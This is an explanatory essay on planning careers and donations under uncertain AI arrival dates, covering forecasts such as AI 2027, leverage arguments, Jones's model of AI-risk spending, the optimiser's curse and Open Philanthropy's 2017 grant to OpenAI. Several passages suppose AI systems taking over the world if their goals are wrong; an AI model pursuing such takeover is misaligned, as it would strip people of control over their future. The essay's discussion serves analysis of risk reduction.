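$$0.55 \times (-0.8) + 0.45 \times 1.2 = +0.10$$

The student should enrol, even though the early case is more likely and contains the median date. Enrolling gains 1.5 times as much in the late case as it loses in the early case, so it is the better choice as long as the early case is less than 60% likely.

Planning for the average date gives the right answer here only because each extra year adds the same benefit. A small chance that AI won't arrive until 2200 would move the average date years later without making the degree more useful.

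In Multiplier's version, the median date is the end of 2033. That leaves seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Five years at 140% equal seven, so planning for the median makes the two options equal. Averaging over the whole range of dates makes the degree slightly better.

### How wide the range is

Even one forecaster can give a very wide range of dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) work together on a forecasting model. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

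| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Multiplier credits with the point about using the whole range, thinks most people should have broad timelines instead of joining a short or a long camp. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. In early 2026, his median for transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong) was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

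Ord expects ministers to misuse a wide range of possible arrival dates by picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear, because by then they may only have time for crude measures.

Ord also thinks people give up too easily on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. It is still better than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good given enough time. For someone who puts the chance of early arrival at one in two, it would have to do more than twice as much good. Both use the right method and disagree only about the probability.

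If AI arrives in 2035, different politicians and perhaps different companies will be in charge, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord concludes that plans for a late arrival should depend less on today's people and technology.

### Which event the date refers to

A reader complained that Ord's examples of transformative AI could happen years apart. AI might be able to take over the world long before it made half of all people permanently unemployable, or long after, and people might argue for years about whether either had happened. Ord agreed that the examples were vague. But a planner who uses a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of today's remote jobs, must also forecast how that milestone relates to the real deadline for solving alignment or agreeing on a pause.

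Multiplier suggests estimating the dates of the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. These are spread over the years before and after any milestone, and some have probably already been made. A student can then ask how many will still be open when she graduates.

The distinction between events became pressing in November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that it will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

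Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. Sceptics think that getting from there to superintelligence needs data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, and the report doesn't address that. Suppose two people both give an 80% chance to superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If one thinks superintelligence would then have an 80% chance of following by the end of the year and the other thinks 20%, their overall estimates for superintelligence in 2027 are 64% and 16%. It would be a mistake to use the date for superhuman AI researchers as the date for superintelligence without estimating how likely one is to follow the other that soon. Lifland and colleagues do include this step in their model, so the objection doesn't undermine their forecast for people who share their view of the step.

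Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Someone making career plans should therefore allow for the chance of a slowdown. A government considering a slowdown needs separate forecasts with and without one, just as it needs separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe in each case.

Forecasts of different events can also seem to conflict more than they do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), a round-up by the blogger thezvi, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. One person could consistently hold both views, because Christiano is describing a danger that might occur and Patel an outcome he thinks likely.

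### Counting early arrival for more

A year of work may do more good in one scenario than in another. Writers on AI risk call this difference leverage. If the student's work would count double in the early case, the calculation becomes

$$2 \times 0.55 \times (-0.8) + 0.45 \times 1.2 = -0.34$$

and she should start work at once. The answer changes as soon as work in the early case counts for more than about 1.2 times as much.

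Multiplier gives two reasons for expecting such a difference, both from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each person's work matters more. That work is also easier to aim well, because we can guess which companies, leaders and techniques will be involved.

The newsletter then applies this to the degree, using Greenblatt's estimates of how the importance of future decisions is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. A student who takes the degree misses the first 15 points and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, which is 18, so the degree is the better choice. If work before 2029 counts triple, the student misses 45 points to gain 18, and the degree is the worse choice. *Multiplier* says its multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from answers to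 a slightly different survey question. But any multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice, so the conclusion would hold even if the figure of three were much too high.

These weights are not probabilities. In the simple example, doubling the early case raises its share of the total from 55% to 71%, but the student still believes the early case is 55% likely and should use that figure to decide how much to save for retirement. A friend who mistook the 71% for a forecast and doubled the early case again would get 83%.

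People sometimes go further and say that we should act as if AI will come soon, because effort matters most in that case. This gives the late case no weight, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose the student could also take a one-year course in 2027 that makes each later year 20% more useful.

| Choice | Early case | Late case | Average | Average if early work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
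| Start work now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-year degree | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.10 | −0.34 |
| One-year course | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.14 |

Someone who acted as if AI were sure to come early would start work now. But the course is better even if early work counts double, and it remains better until early work counts for more than about 3.3 times as much. Leverage is a good reason to give early arrival extra weight, but the advice to plan only for early arrival holds only if the difference in leverage is very large or the plan also works well if AI comes late. Some who give this advice say the second condition is met, because work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at late arrival is often wasted if it comes early.

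The disagreement about writing a book also widens. If a quick project counts triple when AI comes early, someone with Ord's one-in-five estimate would need the book to do 1.75 times as much good as the quick project to justify writing it. Someone who estimates one in two would need it to do four times as much.

### Forethought's comparison of three dates

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research organisation, leaves aside how likely each date is and asks how much good people could do in each world. It divides that good into two parts:

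- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

People who argue that we have more leverage if AI arrives early usually consider only how much we could reduce the risk of takeover. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the world would then probably go wrong in some other way. Two Forethought researchers estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where a takeover has a value of 0 and the best achievable future has a value of 1.

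| Research automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A future without an AI takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a few people might seize power during a sudden change in 2027. The value is also lower for 2045, mainly because China and other authoritarian states would have more influence. To have more impact by preventing takeover in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world, a person would have to be able to reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more there.

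Suppose someone could lower the risk of takeover by 1.4 percentage points in the 2027 world and by one point in the 2035 world. They would have more impact in the 2027 world on the first researcher's figures (0.29 versus 0.27), but more in the 2035 world on the second's (0.068 versus 0.062). If they also think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, they should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by about 2.6 times as much by the first researcher's figures, or 3.1 times as much by the second's.

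Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today exceed the 30% to 50% threshold. Funders probably don't, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. A later date gives them time to build organisations, and perhaps to pay for AI systems that do safety research. Resources could also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But other people's spending would grow too, leaving fewer good opportunities.

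For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on arrival dates around 2045. A takeover seems less likely if the world has longer to prepare, so improving the future that follows is more likely to matter. The researchers couldn't tell whether larger improvements would be possible by then.

They stress that the estimates are rough, and that the same exercise on another day might have put the 2027 world first. This weakens the claim that early dates have more leverage. The claim is plausible for people who can work directly on preventing a takeover, but a foundation, or someone trying to prevent a coup, would need separate support for it before relying on it.

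### How people read AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but nearly all of them still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

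The most likely arrival year is often earlier than the median, because AI can't arrive in the past but might take many decades. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything peaked in 2028, although he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030.

A scenario can also show progress happening too fast if it always follows the most likely next step. Suppose progress needs five steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. Choosing the more likely duration every time gives a total of 30 months. The chance that all five steps go that quickly is only 8%, and the most likely total is 54 months.

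In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) treated the news as a reprieve. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared the team's old most likely year with its new median, and that some had implied the team was once confident of 2027.

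On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 instead adds another year. The reports were right that he now expected AI later, but they exaggerated the change. By April, his median for automated coding had already moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

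Ord worried that once 2027 had passed without incident, people would dismiss the authors and everyone associated with them. A missed date doesn't refute a forecast that gave that date a modest probability. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. If the present term ends without it, we remove the 28% and scale up the rest to total 100%, which raises the chance of arrival in the next term from 35% to 49%.

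The miss is some evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. If we had trusted him and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic had given the present term only a 5% chance, we should now trust the sceptic slightly more, by 57% to 43%. Similarly, if AI does take over research in 2027, as the team now expects, that won't show that anyone should have been certain of it in 2025.

Measuring how fast events are following a scenario is a fairer way to score it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the changes the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, those changes would happen between about June 2027 and September 2028. Both projections assume a constant pace, which would not hold if AI sped up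 progress.

### What past errors imply for present plans

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

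Past errors don't by themselves justify bringing every date forward by a similar amount. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and a forecaster who has already adjusted for an error shouldn't adjust for it again. His two clear misses, on FrontierMath and a coding test, are also weaker evidence than two independent misses would be, because they had the same cause. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue and had aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

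Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. If each range was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more of five independent questions about a quarter of the time. One remedy for misses like these is to widen the range, which is different from moving it earlier.

Other forecasts from the period were accurate or too fast. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that they expected 88% on a popular coding test, and the best model scored 81%. Todd notes that he and most others had correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, so a surprise on a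 benchmark needn't mean an equal surprise in the economy.

Todd's conclusion about those 18 months still holds, and anyone who has ignored the surprises should now give early dates more weight. This changes a plan only if the new estimate crosses the plan's break-even point. If the evidence raises the student's estimate of the early case from 55% to 65%, the degree's average falls from +0.10 to −0.10, and she should no longer prefer it to starting work. The one-year course remains worthwhile until the early case is 80% likely, so the same evidence doesn't change that choice.

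### One plan for everybody

Unlike a person choosing a degree course, a community can prepare for several arrival dates at once. Suppose 100 people can work on either early projects, which pay off only if AI arrives early, or late projects, which pay off only if it arrives late. Suppose also that the value of each kind grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. If early arrival has a 55% chance, putting everyone on early projects has an expected value of 0.55 × √100 = 5.5, while putting 60 people on early projects and 40 on late ones raises it to 7.1. Even if early work counts double, the best split keeps about 14 people on late projects.

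It would therefore be a mistake for all 100 people to read the same forecast, work out which case is more likely, and make the same choice. Each should also consider what the others are doing. If 95 are already preparing for early arrival, the next person does more good by working on projects for late arrival, even with early work counting double.

People disagree about how the real community is split between preparing for early and late arrival. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, but that professionals who work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than hedging. One of his readers thinks these professionals hedge badly, because much of the research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be decades to solve them. Multiplier tentatively suggests that the present balance is close to what its weights imply. Ord admits that it is hard to know everything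 people are working on. The answer matters to the student because the degree is again better than starting work at once if so many people are already preparing for early arrival that her work there would count for less than 1.2 times as much.

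## Dividing money among projects

Someone joining a field does more good where few others are working, and the same is often true of a donor's money. The donor needs to compare a grant's marginal effect, the difference made by the next dollar, with what that dollar would achieve in its best other use. The size of the problem isn't enough to judge this effect, because even when a danger is very large, nobody may know how to use more money to reduce it.

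Suppose project A has done 10 units of good per million dollars so far, and project B has done 4. A has already hired the people it most needed, so its next million would add only 1 unit, while B's would add 3. The next million should go to B, although A has the better record. A donor who gives it to A may never notice the mistake, because A's average would remain higher. If A had already spent $5 million, for example, its average would fall only to 8.5, more than twice B's.

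A donor with several million should keep funding B until B's next million would add no more than A's. The project with the least money does not always have the highest marginal effect. It may have little money because it has no good way to use more.

### Jones's calculation

The best-known estimate of how much to spend on AI risk comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the $10 million at which US government agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). But this is only the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. Jones says that we must also multiply by the effectiveness of the spending, and his rough formula does so:

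$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v = 0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a life, measured in years of average consumption. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If *η* is 0.01, spending 1% more would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%.

Jones's fuller model gives a much higher answer, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, leaving a risk of 0.75%. These assumptions imply an effectiveness of 0.275 at the best level of spending, over 27 times the figure in the rough formula. Two smaller changes partly offset this increase. The spending leaves a risk of 0.67% instead of 1%, and a life is worth about 103 years of consumption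 instead of 180, mainly because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Multiplying the three new numbers gives 19% of consumption, or about 16% of GDP.

However, the 15.8% figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending that much for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. The error comes from mixing years with decades. The model counts ten years of income as one unit of spending, but values a life at 180 of those units when it should be 18. The rough formula has a similar problem. It justifies spending $1,000 per person in total, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year for a decade.

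The table shows what the fuller model gives when the units match.

| Assumptions | Jones's best spending, share of GDP per year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, also counting one future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 5% risk | – | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | – | 15.8% |

The best level of spending is zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's main case, money can remove half of the risk, and people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove that half. Spending a year's GDP removes about half of this removable risk, a benefit worth only about 30% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this benefit by ten, for the ten years of spending, but doesn't multiply the cost, so he concludes that spending is worthwhile. Correcting this error would also raise the share of his simulations in which the best level is zero.

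The correction reverses his result for a 1% risk but only weakens his broader conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP. With his other assumptions unchanged, that conclusion still holds if the risk is above about 2.6%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

### How little is known about effectiveness

Jones has presented the calculation several times since. In July 2025, he still reached 1.8%, but he assumed effectiveness ten times higher and a risk ten times lower. By August, he had returned to the original inputs. In the abstract of the published version, he still says that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers.

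In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) called the $100,000 calculation "incomplete" because it ignores effectiveness. He also made the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which to be justified would have to lower the risk to 340 million Americans by about 0.03 percentage points. On his assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower a 1% risk by about 0.011 points and a 5% risk by about 0.057. His claim is therefore right for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, but wrong for someone who thinks it is 1% and counts only Americans alive today.

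These assumptions about effectiveness are guesses. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the figure of 0.01. He also doubted that we can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Jones ended his July talk by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

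Defence against asteroids is a useful contrast because engineers have tested it, using a NASA spacecraft to change the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, guesses that American efforts have permanently halved the danger to the United States for about $3 billion. This is roughly $0.75 million for each life saved on average, a tenth of the value per life that Jones uses. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should spend substantially more on AI risk, but notes that the technology for reducing it is much less well defined. Nobody has shown that even $300 billion would halve the risk from AI.

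### From willingness to pay to a budget

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. They compare risky AI with a future in which spending a share of consumption every year makes a good outcome certain. They observe that the world spends close to nothing on AI safety and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal".

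This step is a mistake because no available project is certain to eliminate the risk, and actual spending might remove half of it or none. Growiec and Prettner also cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That suggests good projects may be going unfunded, but we can't infer from it what the next project would achieve. This weakens their conclusion, which needs a premise about what the money would accomplish.

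In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) wrote that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and that Jones's analysis implies the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. When the units match, Jones's analysis supports a gap that large only if the risk is above about 2.6% or if the model counts future people. Even then, a donor couldn't use the ratio to work out how much good the next million dollars would do, because a field may eventually need a thousand times more money but have nobody ready to use more this year.

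A commenter replied that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than $10 million. But $10 million is what the US government is willing to pay to save a life, while $5,000 is what it costs a charity to save one, so comparing the two figures can't establish which cause does more good per dollar.

To compare causes fairly, donors need to estimate what the same money would do in each. If the charities could use another $1 billion equally well, they would save 200,000 lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points to save as many. It would have to lower the risk by only 0.00003 points to pass the US government's test, which values the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each. A project could therefore have benefits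 80 times its cost by the government's standard and still save no more lives than the charities would. The required reduction would be smaller for donors who also count future people.

Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the commenter, but thought that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers by their usual standards, not ranking causes. This defence is reasonable, because a government may only need to know whether a programme is worth its cost. A donor with a fixed sum has to know whether spending it elsewhere would be better.

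### Whether almost any improvement is worth its cost

Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI, and argue that the stakes make the cost nearly irrelevant. They write that "virtually anything" governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be "cost-justified". In their view, even if a policy has a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over. They make an exception for harm to innovation, and warn against measures that could backfire.

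"Some positive impact" could be any size. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $1,000 trillion more than a catastrophe, and a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. If it works, it must raise the probability of a good transition by at least 0.002 percentage points to be worth its cost, and by 2 percentage points to be worth a thousand times its cost. If it raises the probability by only 0.0001 percentage points, the expected benefit is $50 million, a twentieth of the cost.

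A measure that passes this test may still be a poor choice. If a government has $1 billion to spend and can choose between expected benefits of $5 billion and $50 billion, both options are worth their cost, but choosing the first gives up $45 billion in expected benefits. Winter and Bullock could reply that governments should pay for both, and a rich government may be able to, since it can borrow. But they also want governments to devote an "almost unlimited" amount of effort and political capital. A legislature that passes a few dozen laws a year can't do that, so it has to choose among good measures.

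The general claim is weaker because it needs an estimate of each measure's effect and a comparison with the alternatives. This does not affect the case for the cheapest proposals. Requiring a few companies to report on their models, for example, takes so little money and effort that it hardly competes with anything else.

### Who gives up the resources

The opportunity cost of a safety project is whatever people would otherwise have done with the same resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works this out for an AI company that wants to give more computing power to safety research. The company can take it from customers or from research that makes AI more capable, and Gan measures the opportunity cost of either choice in services that customers lose.

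Taking computing power from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from capability research delays the end of that research, when customers could have the computing power it was using. In Gan's main scenario, taking the extra computing power from customers does less harm if they would get more than 63.5% of the total once the research is complete. If they would get less, the delay does them little harm, and it is better to take some from capability research as well.

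The answer also depends on how much safety research the company already does. Each cut to customers' services hurts them more than the last, so capability research becomes the better source as the cuts grow. Once customers have given up about a third of their services, capability research is the better source no matter how much computing power they would get later.

The threshold is 63.5% whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 25%, so the size of the risk doesn't affect which source of computing power is better. It does affect how much the safety research helps. At a loss of about two months' worth of services, customer-funded research with the best timing lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the risk to decide how much safety research to require, but not to decide where the computing power should come from.

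### The optimiser's curse

The optimiser's curse also affects donors, because they estimate marginal effects before they choose. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest one is probably highest partly by luck.

Suppose thirty proposals are each worth 1 unit per million dollars, and a donor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking proposal will appear to be worth about 5 units, compared with about 2.7 if there were only three proposals. A donor who considers more proposals should therefore be more skeptical of the highest estimate.

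The remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knows about similar projects:

$$\text{corrected value} = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

Here *m* is the average value of similar projects, *σ* is how much their true values vary, and *ε* is the typical error of the estimate. If *m* = 1, *σ* = 1 and *ε* = 2, the fraction is 1/5, so an estimate of 5 is corrected to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8.

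This correction can change which project a donor should choose. Suppose a less exciting project has an estimate of 3 with an error spread of only 0.5. Its corrected value is 2.6, which is higher than the corrected value of the project estimated at 5. If the two estimates were equally reliable, the correction would lower both but keep their order the same. The donor would still need the corrected values to decide whether either project is better than saving the money.

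Many AI safety grants are high-risk and high-reward, and the optimiser's curse is not a reason to reject them all. A grant with a known 10% chance of doing 50 units of good is worth 5 units and needs no correction, because only the outcome is uncertain. The correction applies when the 10% and the 50 are themselves guesses, and its size depends on how much the true values of projects in the comparison group vary. If research projects have a spread of 3 instead of 1, the estimate of 5 falls only to about 3.8, and the high-risk grant becomes the better choice. Donors can reasonably disagree about that spread, since few AI safety grants have measurable results.

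### Money that replaces other donors' money

A grant makes less difference if somebody else would have paid for the project. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good with a donor's million, but there is an 80% chance that another donor would otherwise fund it. If the first donor pays, the second will spend the money elsewhere and do 2 units of good with it. The first donor's marginal effect is therefore

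$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$$

Suppose a project would do 10 units of good, but there is an 80% chance that another donor would fund it anyway. A second project that would do 4 units of good, and that nobody else would fund, is a slightly better choice. Ignoring the other donor would make the first project look two and a half times as good as the second. It would also be wrong to give no credit for the 80% of cases in which the other donor would have paid, because that donor's money is then free to do good elsewhere.

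Governments affect one another's spending in the same way. Chevalier points out that if rich countries pay for AI safety research, others may rely on it and spend nothing themselves. If each dollar the United States spends leads other countries to spend 40 cents less on similar work, total spending rises by only 60 cents.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant was unusually large for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

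Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It thought OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that a close relationship would help Open Philanthropy influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It said it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

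Critics questioned the deal a month later, long before anybody knew how it would turn out. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to receive, so OpenAI must also have wanted a public endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety. One commenter replied that most of OpenAI's money had only been pledged, so $30 million might matter more than it seemed. The post's author answered that if so, the grant would help expand an organisation they believed was increasing the risk.

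These are the right objections because they concern the grant's marginal effect. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the money did little to speed it up, but also did little good. The grant's value then depended on what the board seat achieved, minus any harm from the endorsement. A later answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, supports this reading. According to that answer, OpenAI didn't depend on the grant, and Karnofsky encouraged its leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to establish what any board member changed.

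Suppose that in 2017 the seat had a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, while the endorsement was certain to raise it by 0.02 points by helping OpenAI to recruit. The grant would then have lowered the risk by 0.03 points on average. With the other figures unchanged, any chance above 4% that the seat would work would have been enough for the grant to lower the risk on average. There would still have been a 90% chance that the seat achieved nothing and the grant did slight harm. Even then, the grant could have been a good decision, provided that no other use of the $30 million was better.

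OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies. This supports Open Philanthropy's forecast, but doesn't show that the grant was wise, because the company might have become just as important and behaved the same way without it. OpenAI's part in the AI race doesn't show that the grant was a blunder, either. Whether the grant was a good decision depends on what Open Philanthropy could have known in 2017 about the influence of a board seat and the effects of an endorsement.

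In its published reasoning for the grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy described the benefits of the partnership in detail but didn't weigh the possibility that its support would speed up the AI race or give the company credibility it hadn't earned. This is the mistake of counting only benefits. Open Philanthropy may have considered these harms privately, since it said its full thinking would be too difficult to explain. The omission weakens the published case for the grant but doesn't show that the grant was a bad choice.

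Open Philanthropy also had a reason to want an outside opinion. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Such ties can help a funder understand an organisation, but they can also make its staff seem more trustworthy than they would to a stranger. The optimiser's curse is worse when this kind of error raises one estimate, and the formula for correcting random errors doesn't remove it.

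### Money already spent

Money already spent on a grant is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover. Open Philanthropy planned to base any renewal on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. These are the right questions because they are about what another grant would do. Renewing the grant so that the first $30 million wouldn't go to waste would have been a mistake.

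Suppose a safety project has spent $8 million, needs $2 million more to finish, and will do 6 units of good once finished. If another project would do 8 units of good with the same $2 million, the donor should fund that one instead, even though the first is four-fifths complete. If the first project needed only $1 million more, and the other would do 4 units of good with that amount, finishing the first would be better. The earlier spending matters here only because it reduced the amount still needed.

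People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a project because it has wasted money. If the first $8 million produced nothing, that is evidence that the next $2 million may produce nothing either, and the donor should expect less from it. But the project may have learned which methods fail, or have since replaced its managers. As with any other grant, the donor should ask what the next $2 million would achieve and whether another project could do more with it.
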